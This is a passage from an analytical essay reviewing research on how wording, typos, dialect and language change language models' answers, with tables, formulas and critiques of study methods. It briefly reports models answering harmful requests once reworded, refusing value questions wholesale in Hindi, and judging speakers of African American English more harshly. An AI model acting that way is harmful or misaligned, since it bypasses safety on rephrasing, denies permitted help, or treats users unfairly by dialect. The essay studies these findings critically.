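| Exact | 0.93, 0.42 | 0.92, 0.51 | 0.94, 0.40 |
| Synonym | 0.91, 0.40 | 0.91, 0.43 | 0.93, 0.42 |
| Antonym | 0.90, 0.41 | 0.90, 0.49 | 0.93, 0.56 |
| Nonsense | 0.24, 0.25 | 0.22, 0.27 | 0.13, 0.24 |
| Paraphrase | 0.53, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.63 | 0.84, 0.50 |

The smallest model got 93 per cent of the answers right with the template it had learned for that kind of fact, but only 42 per cent with a template from another subject area. The largest model had a similar drop. Within the same subject area, it did as well on antonyms as on synonyms, which Shaib and colleagues take as evidence that grammar can override meaning.

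The scores for nonsense prompts count against the strongest version of that claim, that grammar alone produced the answers. These prompts keep the grammar, so they should then have scored about as well as synonyms, but they scored only between 0.13 and 0.24. They also did slightly better with a template from the wrong subject area, so the template probably didn't produce the correct answers they did get. In "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which is not a representative example, it is more likely that the word "Paris" suggested France by itself.

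Some of the antonyms were also not fully opposite in meaning. The training sentence for countries said that a place "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" its country. The antonym version said that the place is perceived "to lack a superficial detachment with" the country. To lack detachment is to be attached, so a careful reader might complete both sentences the same way. Other antonyms did reverse the meaning, including one about names that rarely connect.

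Another problem is that Shaib and colleagues deliberately kept the training sentences vague, so that no word would give away the subject area. This left the form of the sentence as the only clue to what kind of answer they wanted. The United Kingdom is associated with London, England and many other things. When OLMo-2 7B was given the countries template and the expected answer was London, it wrote "England", which the researchers counted as wrong. A person who had studied the same examples might well have done the same. The experiment shows that a model can learn to rely on grammar when nothing else separates the subject areas, but in ordinary text the meaning usually separates them too.

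The tests on models as released therefore matter more. Shaib and colleagues used two tasks from a public training collection, judging whether a tweet is positive, negative or neutral and judging whether one sentence follows from another. When they replaced words in the tweet task with synonyms, accuracy was lower across domains than within them, at 0.48 against 0.85 in OLMo-2 7B, 0.44 against 1.00 in GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 against 0.69 in GPT-4o. Llama 4 Maverick showed no such drop on the tweets and almost none on the other task.

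However, the method itself creates part of the difference. For each item, Shaib and colleagues counted a template as within the domain if the model had answered its original wording correctly, and as across domains if it had not. A model that succeeded with one wording will probably succeed with a near copy, and a model that failed will probably fail again, whether because it learned a link with grammar or because the instruction was unclear. They also describe their results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 as speculative, because they couldn't confirm that those models had trained on this collection. They did not test reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering.

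Some individual replies are better evidence that a model can miss a change in meaning. The researchers showed GPT-4o-mini a tweet by someone looking forward to playing a computer game and asked what was *not* the tweet's attitude. The model replied that the attitude was positive, as if the "not" were missing. When it had answered a tweet prompt correctly in its original form, it gave the same answer to the antonym version half the time. The question is odd and has two correct answers, and a person might have taken the "not" for a mistake. Still, the model kept its answer when the meaning changed, which is the kind of failure that could show a model ignoring meaning.

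The paraphrase results suggest that the fine-tuned models didn't ignore meaning altogether. The paraphrases had unfamiliar grammar, so a model that responded to grammar alone should have failed on them. Within the domain, the smallest model got 53 per cent of them right and the largest got 84 per cent. The models seem to have used both meaning and grammar, but relied too much on grammar.

### Typos and tone in medical questions

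People differ in how they write to chatbots about their health. *The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such differences affect the advice. Four models answered 61 questions from cancer patients, accompanied by medical records that GPT-4 had generated, and 147 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask doctors questions. The models were GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3, and Palmyra-Med, which specialises in medicine.

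The researchers made nine altered versions of each message. Two changed or removed the patient's gender, in cases where gender had no bearing on the illness. The others changed the style or the typing. The researchers recorded whether each reply advised the patient to manage at home, to see a clinician, or to have a test or other resource. They subtracted a same-form baseline from their results.

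The table shows the effect on advice about managing at home, in percentage points above the baseline. The last column includes only changes from advising against managing at home to advising it.

| Change to the message | All changes in advice | Changes towards less care |
|---|---|---|
| Colourful language | 12.9 | 6.5 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 3.0 |
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.0 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 3.5 |
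| Extra spaces and line breaks | 6.4 | 3.6 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 3.6 |

Advice on whether to see a clinician was steadier, with 0.9 to 5.4 points of extra change.

The typos, spaces and lower-case letters are the clearest cases of surface-form sensitivity. These changes came from a simple rule and carry almost no information about the illness. Models may be sensitive to them because a misspelled or capitalised word can take up more tokens than its usual form, so a difference that a reader barely notices can give the model quite different input. Gourabathina and colleagues did not test this explanation.

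The two changes of tone had larger effects, but these are harder to interpret. The smaller Llama 3 model wrote those versions and may have changed more than the tone. For uncertain language, it was told to add words such as "possibly", "maybe" and "suppose". A patient who says they "possibly" had chest pain is making a weaker claim than one who says they had it, so a change in advice could be a response to the meaning.

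Gourabathina and colleagues stress that the altered messages led models to recommend less care. Where they had clinicians' answers to compare with, colourful language raised the rate of wrong advice to manage at home by 5.9 points. But while nearly all the extra changes with lower-case text were towards less care, only about half of those with colourful language were, and very few of those with typos. The researchers say they wanted to show that responses change, and don't claim that any particular alteration reliably shifts them in one direction.

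A second test used 1,333 cases with known diagnoses, most of them from medical exams. Each of seven alterations lowered the models' accuracy, by about 7 points on average. Accuracy fell by 7.5 points when the model received a case as a plain description and by 7.6 when it received the same facts over several turns of conversation, so the figures don't support Gourabathina and colleagues' claim that conversation makes the problem worse.

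Whether doctors are steadier is a separate question, which Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *The MedPerturb Dataset*, put to 36 medical students and four models. They concluded that changes of style and gender affected the models more. To compare the two groups, they used mutual information, a measure of how much one answer reveals about another:

MI = Σ *P*(*a*, *b*) log [*P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*) *P*(*b*))]

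Here *a* is the answer to the original message and *b* is the answer to the altered one. The sum runs over the four combinations of yes and no. A higher value is supposed to mean steadier decisions.

This measure understates the consistency of anyone who nearly always gives the same answer, and the models almost never recommended managing at home. Suppose a model says no to 98 patients in 100 and its answers never change with the style. With logarithms to base 2, it scores only 0.14, because its second answer was easy to guess without knowing the first. A student who says yes to half the patients, and changes one answer in five when the style changes, scores 0.28 and so appears more consistent than the model. The reported difference may still be real, but showing it would require a count of changed answers.

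The researchers did count changed answers in another part of the study, which replaced the original case descriptions with AI-written conversations and summaries. The students changed their recommendations more than the models did. They may have had good reason to, since the rewritten versions could have left out or played down some symptoms.

### Dialect and judgements of the speaker

In *The Medium is the Message*, the models also guessed patients' gender from messages with the gender markers removed, and their advice varied with the guess. Style can therefore affect an answer through what a model infers about the writer. Sociolinguists use the matched-guise technique to study the same tendency in people. Listeners hear recordings in different dialects or languages and say what they think of the speakers.

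Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted the technique to language models in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*. They gave models texts with the same meaning in African American English and Standard American English, and compared the traits the models associated with the writers. The models included GPT-2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Facebook's RoBERTa and Google's T5, according to Stanford HAI's *Covert Racism in AI*.

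Gupta writes in *AI generates harsher punishments for people who use Black dialect* that language models produced words like "brilliant" and "ambitious" when asked directly about Black people, but words like "suspicious" and "ignorant" when given text in African American English that didn't mention race. A later paper, *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026), reports that the models' associations with the dialect were more negative than any human stereotypes about African Americans recorded since the 1930s. Larger models were no better, and training on human ratings widened the gap between what models said openly about race and how they judged the dialect.

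Those models are old, but researchers are still investigating the problem. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) had models rate the writers of matched tweets on a scale, either one tweet at a time or in pairs. The bias was stronger in pairs. If it came from failing to recognize that two texts mean the same thing, it should have been weaker in pairs, where the shared meaning is easier to see. But asking a model to compare two writers may also suggest that they differ, and dialect is the only difference between the tweets.

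*Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) points to two possible causes. African American English makes up between 0.007 and 0.18 per cent of the documents in major training collections, partly because filters remove it. Reward models, which score a model's replies during later training, also tend to give lower scores to text in the dialect.

The models treated dialect as evidence about a speaker's character and consistently drew the same kind of conclusion, so their prejudice was neither random instability nor a failure to notice meaning. They probably learned this from people, who also judge speakers by their dialect. Sensitivity to surface form can therefore be a way in which models resemble humans, even if the models' judgements were more extreme.

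### When style ought to change an answer

Style should affect an answer if it makes some relevant fact more or less likely. In symbols, let *R* be the relevant fact, *m* what the message literally says, and *s* its style. The style matters if

*P*(*R* | *m*, *s*) ≠ *P*(*R* | *m*).

For example, if someone who normally writes clearly suddenly sends garbled messages, they may be having a stroke, and a doctor should consider how the messages are written as well as what they say. A few typos from a stranger are much weaker evidence of a stroke, because many healthy people type badly.

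Even when style carries information, it may only affect how the answer should be phrased. Someone who writes informally may prefer plain words to medical terms, but should get the same advice as anyone else about whether to go to hospital. The tests by Zhou and colleagues and by Gourabathina and colleagues measured the substance of the replies, so a change of tone alone would not have counted as a failure.

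The direction in which a model's answers change helps to show how it uses style. If the model treats a style as information, its answers should tend to move the same way each time, as the judgements of dialect did. Changes in both directions, like those Zhou and colleagues found, look more like instability. Even a consistent change can rest on a bad inference. A listener may be able to infer from a dialect where a speaker grew up or which community she belongs to, but it is no evidence that she is ignorant or aggressive.

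Some changes may have no single correct response. When a patient hedges about chest pain, one doctor might treat the report as less certain, another might worry that the patient is playing down the symptoms, and a third might ask a question before deciding. If a test records only whether the model advised staying at home, asking a question earns no credit.

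## How chatbots' values and choice of language vary

Many of the questions people ask chatbots have no single correct answer. Someone thinking of leaving her job may get a reply that stresses the risks or one that encourages her, and either could be good advice. If the balance between caution and encouragement changes with the language of the conversation, neither version is a factual error. The change would still mean that the form of a question affects which considerations a model gives weight to.

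### Values in real conversations

The largest study of this kind, Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* (2026), analysed 309,815 real, anonymised conversations in which someone had given Claude a subjective task. The sample was split equally across three models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) and the 20 languages people use most on Claude.ai, with about 5,000 conversations for each combination of model and language. Anthropic defines the values it studied as "values reflected by Claude's behaviour and outputs", as quoted in The Week's *Why AI behaves differently in different languages*, and doesn't claim that Claude holds values as a person does.

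The scoring had four steps:

1. Anthropic started from the 3,307 values that Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025), in *Values in the Wild*, had found in replies by earlier Claude models, and grouped them by hand into 339.
2. A Claude model marked each of the 339 as present or absent in every conversation. It also labelled the task, the topic and the values that the user expressed.
3. The researchers used statistics to remove differences that went with the task, the topic or the user's values.
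4. Software looked for values that tended to appear together and used them to place each conversation on four axes.

The table shows the languages in which Claude leaned furthest towards each end.

| Axis | Towards the first end | Towards the second end |
|---|---|---|
| Deference or caution | Arabic | English |
| Warmth or rigour | Hindi, Arabic | English, Russian |
| Depth or brevity | English | Arabic |
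| Candour or execution | Dutch | Indonesian |

Claude's responses differed most between languages in warmth and candour. Candour here means being open about uncertainty and mistakes, as opposed to giving a polished, confident result. In Hindi and Arabic, Claude was more often polite and playful and more often praised the person's ideas. In English and Russian, it more often challenged assumptions and asked for evidence.

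Anthropic charts the differences between languages and gives figures for those between models, which it calls small compared with the variation between conversations. On the axis from deference to caution, Opus 4.7 was on average 0.24 standard deviations towards caution, and Sonnet 4.6 was 0.14 towards deference. If positions on the axis follow a bell curve, a random Opus 4.7 conversation would be more cautious than a random Sonnet 4.6 one about 61 per cent of the time. The choice among the three models accounts for roughly 3 per cent of the variation on this axis.

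Together, the four axes capture 15 per cent of the variation in Claude's values. This 15 per cent includes variation from every cause that remained after the statistical adjustment, so it doesn't measure how much language affects those values.

### Why the same topic may hide different requests

People who write in different languages also ask for different things. If Hindi speakers on Claude.ai more often wanted comfort and Russian speakers more often wanted a contract checked, Claude would seem warmer in Hindi even if the language itself had no effect on its responses. Anthropic adjusted for task, topic and user values, but this corrects for such differences only to the extent that the labels capture them.

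Suppose two groups of people, writing in different languages, ask Claude for feedback on business plans. Claude replies warmly to 70 per cent of beginners and 40 per cent of experienced owners, whatever the language. If beginners make up 80 per cent of one group and 30 per cent of the other, Claude will be warm in 64 per cent of the first group's conversations and 49 per cent of the second's. The 15-point gap comes from the different shares of beginners, since the topic is the same and language has no effect.

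The adjustment could also remove too much. A friendly reply from Claude may make the user friendlier too, so treating the user's friendliness as a separate cause would hide part of what Claude did.

The labels themselves may depend on language. According to The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian* (2026), Sonnet 4.6 assigned them, so it was labelling its own replies and those of related models. It might count a polite Hindi phrase as warmth but overlook an equally friendly phrase in Russian. Anthropic tested the method on 800 conversations translated into eight languages, where a change of label would suggest a fault in the labelling or the translation, but it couldn't rule out remaining bias.

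Anthropic gives the example of two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and come away with different impressions of how good it is. Its results make this plausible, but the study didn't observe it, because no two people in the sample deliberately sent the same request in different languages.

### The same questions in translation

A forum post, *Do frontier LLMs still express different values in different languages?*, describes a test that avoids the problem by translating the same prompts. The author asked two Claude models (Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6) and two OpenAI models (GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini) to score sensitive topics from 0 to 100 for "how important and positive they are for society". Each model scored each topic 20 times in each of four languages.

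Arabic prompts moved all the models' scores in broadly the same direction. Homosexuality, premarital sex and abortion generally got lower scores, while Islam, Christianity and religion in general got higher ones. Gender equality, democracy and free speech changed comparatively little. In Chinese, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 gave homosexuality relatively high scores.

The standard deviation of a topic's scores across languages averaged 6.9 points in Opus 4.6, 6.0 in GPT-5.4, and 4.2 in each of the smaller models. Chance is unlikely to explain all of this variation, because each score is an average of 20 samples. If repeated answers to one prompt had a standard deviation of 10 points, chance would make the averages vary by only about 2.2 points. The difference between larger and smaller models was not statistically significant.

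Almost all of Sonnet 4.6's answers were between 60 and 70. A model that answers 65 to every question will look perfectly consistent across languages, whether or not its judgements are. In Hindi, Sonnet refused to answer in all 20 samples, which no other model did in any language.

The Arabic results may have a more innocent explanation. When the question is in Arabic, the word "society" may suggest an Arabic-speaking society, and a model might then estimate how important religion is there. It would be answering a slightly different question in each language, as people do when they take "the president" to mean their own. The author also warns that translation can change meaning and that a single number leaves out much of a judgement.

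Piper (2025), in *Do AIs think differently in different languages?*, found less variation. She wrote 15 questions based on the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their beliefs, and paid translators to put them into French, Spanish, Arabic, Hindi and Chinese. She asked ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp each question three times in English and three times in each of the other languages.

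The models gave similar answers about gender equality in every language, even where many speakers of that language would disagree. When a woman wrote that her husband had hit her during an argument, every model in every language told her that it wasn't her fault and suggested where to find help. ChatGPT advised a parent who disapproved of a gay son to listen and not to judge him, whether the parent wrote in English, Chinese or Arabic.

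In one exception, when a user asked in English about attending a protest against new labour laws, DeepSeek helped them reassure a worried sister. In Chinese, it also reliably tried to talk the user out of going. ChatGPT didn't do this in Chinese, so language alone can't explain the difference. In another exception, models refused some borderline questions in English and French but generally answered them in Hindi, Arabic and Chinese, the reverse of Sonnet 4.6's behaviour in Hindi.

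Open-ended questions produced more variation than requests to agree or disagree. When asked which qualities children should learn, ChatGPT put good manners first in Chinese and tolerance first in English. DeepSeek chose tolerance when asked in Chinese, so this difference may not be cultural, and Piper warns against inventing cultural explanations for random variation.

She is right to be careful with only three answers per language. Even if a model mentions tolerance half the time in every language, there is a 28 per cent chance that, across six languages, it will mention tolerance in all three answers in at least one language and in none of the three in at least one other.

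Piper's results and the forum post's don't necessarily conflict. They cover different models, and a score can fall from 85 to 70 while the advice to a parent stays the same. Scores are sensitive to small shifts, but Piper's full replies better show whether a shift would matter to the person asking.

Piper's test and the forum post's used the same questions in every language, so differences in what speakers ask about can't explain their results. Anthropic's study can't fully rule out that explanation, but it is the only one of the three to rule out the possibility that values vary only when researchers write questions to provoke such variation. Piper's professional translations make clumsy wording a less likely cause, while the forum post's 20 samples do more to rule out chance.

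### Replies in the wrong language

Chatbots sometimes reply partly or wholly in the wrong language. Marchisio, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs*, call this "language confusion" and describe three forms of it. A model given an Arabic prompt may reply entirely in English, write some lines in each language, or insert single English words into an Arabic sentence. The researchers tested 15 languages and found severe confusion in the chat versions of Meta's Llama and in Mistral's models. Those models are now old, so we can infer little about current chatbots from their error rates.

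Models can make such errors because they choose each token from a vocabulary that covers every language, and nothing forbids an English token in an Arabic sentence. Once a few English words appear, more English becomes the likely continuation. *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Llama 3 8B frequently switched languages partway through its replies. Most of the unintended switches were into English, as one would expect from a model trained on far more English than any other language.

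These errors differ from the factual inconsistency found by asking the same question in several languages. The content of the reply may be good, but a user who can't read English would gain nothing from it.

### Reasoning in two languages

Some reasoning models mix languages in their written working. The best-known case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an experimental model that the Chinese company DeepSeek describes in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its working sometimes combined English and Chinese, the two main languages of its training text.

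DeepSeek trained it by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever leads to a reward. For each question the model made 16 attempts, and a program gave each attempt *i* a reward *r*ᵢ for a correct answer and a suitable layout. The training then compared the attempts with one another:

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the rewards) / standard deviation of the rewards

Training made attempts with a positive *A* more likely and those with a negative *A* less likely. If 4 of the 16 attempts were correct, and a correct answer earned 1 point and a wrong one 0, each correct attempt would get an *A* of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. *A* applied to the whole attempt and did not depend on its language. A switch into English in a correct attempt would therefore become more likely, whether or not it had helped.

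For the released model, R1, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language:

language reward = words in the target language / all words in the working

Working that was 80 per cent Chinese in reply to a Chinese question would thus earn 0.8. DeepSeek says the reward made the working easier to read but slightly reduced performance. That drop is thin evidence that mixing languages helps, though later papers often cite it, because DeepSeek measured it on a much smaller model with 7 billion weights. The reward made that model slightly worse at programming and barely changed its results in mathematics. It also didn't end the mixing, which a press release from Nature Asia lists among R1's remaining limitations.

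Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, studied the causes and effects of language mixing. They gave several models 500 mathematics problems in Chinese and English. The table shows the percentage of problems on which each model switched language, not counting formulas.

| Model | Latest kind of training | Chinese problems | English problems |
|---|---|---|---|
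| Qwen2.5-32B | Predicting text | 14.8 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Human examples and ratings | 8.8 | 0.0 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Rewards for correct answers | 77.4 | 0.6 |
| QwQ-32B | Rewards for correct answers | 29.2 | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Human examples and ratings | 8.4 | 0.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Rewards for correct answers | 10.9 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Rewards for correct answers and one language | 27.1 | 0.0 |

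Nearly all of the models' switches were from Chinese into English. Li and colleagues conclude that rewards for correct answers encourage models to mix languages, though they call this preliminary because the models also differ in other ways. The Qwen models fit this conclusion well, but the DeepSeek models fit it less well. R1-Zero mixed languages hardly more than V3, and R1 mixed them more than R1-Zero even though its training included a reward against mixing. Li and colleagues suggest that their results may differ from DeepSeek's because they always chose the most likely token.

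To test whether mixing languages helps, researchers prevented QwQ-32B-Preview from using English words on the Chinese problems. Its accuracy fell by 5.6 points, or 28 problems out of 500. Some of its usual English had an obvious purpose. "Undefined" has a precise meaning in mathematics, while one Chinese equivalent can also mean "meaningless", and the English word takes one token where the Chinese takes two. The model also used English for technical terms and for stock phrases such as "wait a minute". When stuck, it sometimes switched entirely to English, often without finding the solution.

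Li and colleagues acknowledge that banning words may itself hurt performance, because the model has to continue a sentence with words it would not otherwise have produced. But the same ban, when it limited QwQ to Chinese, improved its performance on problems from the Chinese university entrance examination. Each language probably helps with the kind of problem that its training text covers best.

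They call mixing "a strategic reasoning behavior", which seems too strong. In another experiment, a small additional network used QwQ's hidden states to predict whether switching languages would help, and blocked or forced switches accordingly. Accuracy rose by 1.6 points on the mathematics problems and 2.9 on the exam problems, although the gains varied considerably between trials. If such a simple addition can improve the timing of switches, QwQ's own timing wasn't very good.

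Other studies also give modest support for mixing languages. *Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought* (2025) describes models trained to reason in English while keeping names, quotations and key terms in Korean. They usually did better than models that reasoned in only one of the languages, but reasoning only in Korean worked better for questions about Korean culture. In *x1* (2026), answers with more mixing than before did slightly better than those with less. This correlation could arise if certain problems both encourage mixing and suit the model. Li and colleagues also mention a contrary result from a smaller model on a single set of logic puzzles.

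Piper noticed that in the chat window, Claude Sonnet 4.5 thought in English about questions in other languages and then translated its reply. She suggests this could explain why the models' views varied so little. It can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o's answers were also similar across languages, and it doesn't write out its reasoning before it replies. A model that uses largely the same internal concepts across languages, as researchers found LLaMA2 does, could also give similar answers without writing anything in English first.

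### Personas, audiences and habits

One explanation for the differences in values is that each language brings out a different persona. If a network learns to simulate many characters, as the persona selection model proposes, a prompt in Arabic might select one that resembles the writers of Arabic text. The lower scores for premarital sex and the higher ones for religion would then reflect the views of a single devout character. But that character would also have to rate Christianity more highly, and gender equality and democracy about the same. Such a character could exist, but the results are little evidence of one, and the post's author says they don't prove that the model has a coherent set of values for each language.

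Personas are even less likely to explain why models mix languages while reasoning. QwQ writes "undefined" in the middle of a Chinese sentence and continues the same calculation, with no sign that its persona has changed.

Claude may instead be adapting its tone to its audience without changing its views, as a teacher might joke with one family and be formal with another. Conventions of politeness differ between languages, so extra warmth in Hindi could be good manners, and bilingual people make similar adjustments. If a model were adapting its opinions too, they should move closer to those of the people it is talking to, but Piper found that they mostly didn't. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, compared models' answers with surveys of public opinion and likewise conclude that a model can be skilled in a language without sharing its speakers' values. It isn't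 known whether Claude's tone suits Hindi speakers, and Anthropic says it doesn't yet know what variation users want.

Adapting to an audience also can't explain replies in the wrong language, since these serve the reader badly. Habits inherited from the training text explain them better, because the wrong language is mostly English, which has the most text. Anthropic suggests a similar cause for the differences in values. Training Claude to express consistent values may work better in languages with plenty of data, and some languages may be over-represented in professional writing, which has its own tone.

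This explanation can fit any result, because everything a model does comes from its training somehow. To be useful, it has to predict which languages will differ and how. Training on Chinese text doesn't by itself explain DeepSeek's advice about the protest, since ChatGPT learned from Chinese text too, so something particular to DeepSeek's data or later training must be involved. Sonnet 4.6's refusals in Hindi also look more like an accident of that model's training than a general feature of Hindi.

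The same behaviour can be both habit and adaptation. A model may have learned to be warm in Hindi because Hindi conversations in its training text were warm, and that warmth may also suit the people who write to it. Researchers could separate the two by sending Claude requests in English and telling it that the reader is a Hindi speaker in Delhi. If it became as warm as it is in Hindi, its idea of the audience could explain the difference. If it became warm only when the request was in Hindi, the language of the request would explain it. Manev's experiments with Gemma suggest that a model can adapt when told whose perspective to take, but they don't show that it does the same when only the language changes.

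## What model errors show when set beside human errors

GPT-3.5 could add numbers written out in English words but often failed when the words were German. A critic might conclude that it never really learned to add and got the English sums right by some shallower method. Whether that follows depends on how often a system that can add would make the same mistake. People are a natural comparison because they can add but still get sums wrong.

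### From a failure to a missing capacity

Grzankowski and colleagues call the critic's reasoning the robustness strategy and set it out in three steps:

1. If a model has a certain capacity, it should do well on every type of task for which that capacity is enough.
2. The model fails at one of these tasks.
3. So we should be less confident that the model has the capacity, because the capacity no longer best explains its successes.

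Taken literally, the first step asks too much, because no human capacity is that reliable. The argument works better with a weaker premise, that a system with the capacity will fail less often than one without it. The conclusion only asks us to lower our confidence, and we can use Bayes' rule to work out by how much. If *C* means that the model has the capacity and *F* means that it fails the test, then

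*P*(*C* | *F*) = *P*(*F* | *C*) *P*(*C*) / [*P*(*F* | *C*) *P*(*C*) + *P*(*F* | not *C*) *P*(not *C*)].

Suppose we start with even odds that a model can add, and we think it would fail a certain test with probability 0.2 if it could add and 0.6 if it couldn't. If it fails, our confidence that it can add should fall from 50 to 25 per cent. Now suppose we learn that the test's awkward format would make even a model that could add fail half the time. The first probability rises from 0.2 to 0.5, and the same failure lowers our confidence only to about 45 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show how two people can see the same failure and draw different conclusions about what a model can do.

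Repeated failures are stronger evidence only if they are independent. With the awkward format, five independent failures would lower our confidence to about 29 per cent. But if the format causes all five, the last four add little to the evidence from the first. Removing the awkward format and testing the model again is more informative, because the format could not explain another failure.

The critic also has to say which tasks a given capacity is enough to perform. Grzankowski and colleagues call this the specificity problem. For example, people usually feel uncomfortable when evidence contradicts what they believe. A system's lack of this discomfort would show that it has no beliefs only if the discomfort is part of what a belief is, rather than a side effect. Similarly, the critic has to decide whether knowing that Rabat is the capital of Morocco includes being able to say so in Swedish.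 We would expect this of a person who spoke Swedish well, but not of one who spoke none.

### When something blocks a capacity

Language models became notorious for miscounting the letter "r" in "strawberry". A model may receive the word as three tokens, such as "str", "aw" and "berry", so it does not receive the letters individually. Grzankowski and colleagues compare this to a limit on perception, which is weak evidence of whether the model can count. Tokenization only partly excuses the error, because a model could learn the word's spelling from other text. Still, a model that miscounts letters may correctly count the sheep in a story.

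Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the mistake of assuming that a failure always means the capacity is missing. Among the several other causes of failure they describe is a test that demands an extra skill. Hu and Frank, whose work they discuss, tested grammar by asking models whether "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied" was better English. They also compared the probabilities the models gave the two sentences, and by this measure the models often did better. A model can therefore favour correct grammar when it writes but do badly when asked about grammar. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point about tests of whether a model can track a character's false beliefs. A model that can't reply in the required format may still give the right ending a higher probability.

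A model may also fail because it does too little computation before answering. Millière and Rathkopf give the example of Huginn-0125, an experimental model that can repeat an internal step as many times as researchers allow before it answers. It was given a sentence about someone who was putting glow sticks into jars and needed larger jars, and had to complete it by naming what was too big. With the same weights and the same question, the model favoured "jars" after few repetitions and "glow sticks", the correct answer, after more.

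Finally, one process inside a model can interfere with another. Researchers trained a small network to do modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock. The network developed a general method, but answers it had memorised earlier got in the way, and it did badly on new sums until further training removed those answers.

People get help with these problems that models may not. In one study, people did better than models at matching subjects with verbs in sentences with nested clauses, but the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, and the models had received none. When Andrew Lampinen gave models a few examples first, they did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had been tested on.

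This defence could excuse any failure, because someone can always suggest a hidden obstacle. To limit this, Millière and Rathkopf propose that an obstacle counts as separate from the capacity only if it comes from parts of the system that don't contribute to its successes. Researchers usually have to look inside the model to check this, as they did when they repaired answers by skipping a model's last layers.

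Even then, the boundary can be hard to draw. Models did well on puzzles that required them to work out how one string of letters had changed and then change another string in the same way. They did worse when Lewis and Mitchell shuffled the alphabet. Webb and colleagues replied that a shuffled alphabet forces the solver to count positions, which models do badly without a tool. People, as Millière and Rathkopf acknowledge, also have to keep track of positions, although they can look back at the alphabet. A critic could say that anyone who understands the puzzle should manage this much counting. More test scores would not settle this disagreement, which is another instance of the specificity problem.

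Millière and Rathkopf also warn against "mechanistic chauvinism", the assumption that a model can't really have a capacity if it uses a different method from people. A model with a general method of addition can add, however odd the method, so a difference in mechanism, even in kind, need not count against competence. A model that looked up every sum in an enormous memorised table could not add, because it would fail on sums outside the table. Robustness matters because it helps distinguish the general method from the table.

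### Mistakes that people make too

It is easy to hold models to a standard that people don't meet. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) calls this "anthropofabulation", the philosopher Cameron Buckner's word for judging other creatures or machines against an inflated picture of human ability. For example, a critic might expect near-perfect grammar from a model but overlook people's grammatical mistakes.

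When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people say two, even though they know Noah built it. Grzankowski and colleagues report that early or smaller language models often gave the same answer. They see a similar mistake in a riddle about a boy whose father dies in a car crash. The surgeon refuses to operate because the boy is the surgeon's son, and the traditional answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Some models still gave that answer in a version where the mother dies in the crash.

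In both cases, a familiar question seems to bring up a learned answer before anyone checks the details, though Grzankowski and colleagues admit that people may be less easily fooled by the altered riddle. Their comparison shows that an error of this type doesn't prove that a system can't reason, since people who miss the mistake about Moses can reason. But the comparison is weak evidence that models and people make the error for the same reason, because almost any wrong answer related to the right one could be attributed to association.

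Rewording a question can also change people's decisions, even when its meaning stays the same. Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked people to choose between two responses to a disease expected to kill 600. When one group read that the first programme would save 200 people for certain, 72 per cent chose it over a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. Another group read that 400 people would die under the same programme, and only 22 per cent chose it.

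That is a larger shift than rewording usually caused in the safety tests by Zhou and colleagues. Each framing also pushed people in a consistent direction, towards certainty when they thought about lives saved and towards the gamble when they thought about deaths. Rewording a harmful request made some models refuse requests they had answered and answer requests they had refused, with little overall change. Sensitivity to wording therefore doesn't distinguish models from people. Changes in both directions may do so, but to show this researchers would have to give people the same reworded requests and see how often each person changed their mind.

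The mistakes image classifiers make on altered pictures are a better candidate for a non-human error, because people looking at the same pictures don't make them. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite work by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues showing that the classifiers respond consistently to features of the picture that people can't detect. On this account, a classifier that calls a strawberry a toy poodle has learned to use information that people can't see, so its error isn't random.

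This explanation suggests that the classifiers have learned something. But if a classifier relies on a texture that nobody can see, its concept of a strawberry is not quite ours, even if it labels nearly every ordinary photograph correctly. The robustness argument therefore gives little reason to deny that the classifier can recognise strawberries, but good reason to doubt that it recognises them as people do.

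### When people change language

People's answers can also depend on language. Costa, Foucart and colleagues (2014), in *Your Morals Depend on Language*, asked whether it was right to push a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley from killing five people. In their larger experiment, 725 native speakers of Spanish or English read the question either in their native language or in the other, which they had learned as a foreign language. Of those who read it in their native language, 18 per cent chose to push the man, compared with 44 per cent of those who read it in the foreign one. When the choice was to pull a switch that would divert the trolley towards one man, 81 per cent chose to pull it in their native language and 80 per cent in the foreign one.

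Poor comprehension is unlikely to explain the result, since language made no difference in the switch version. Costa and colleagues suggest that a foreign language dulls the emotional reaction to pushing someone. In a meta-analysis of similar experiments, Circi and colleagues (2021) also found that people made different moral choices in a foreign language. Each person in the original experiment answered in only one language, but if the two groups were alike, at least 26 in every 100 people would have answered differently in their other language.

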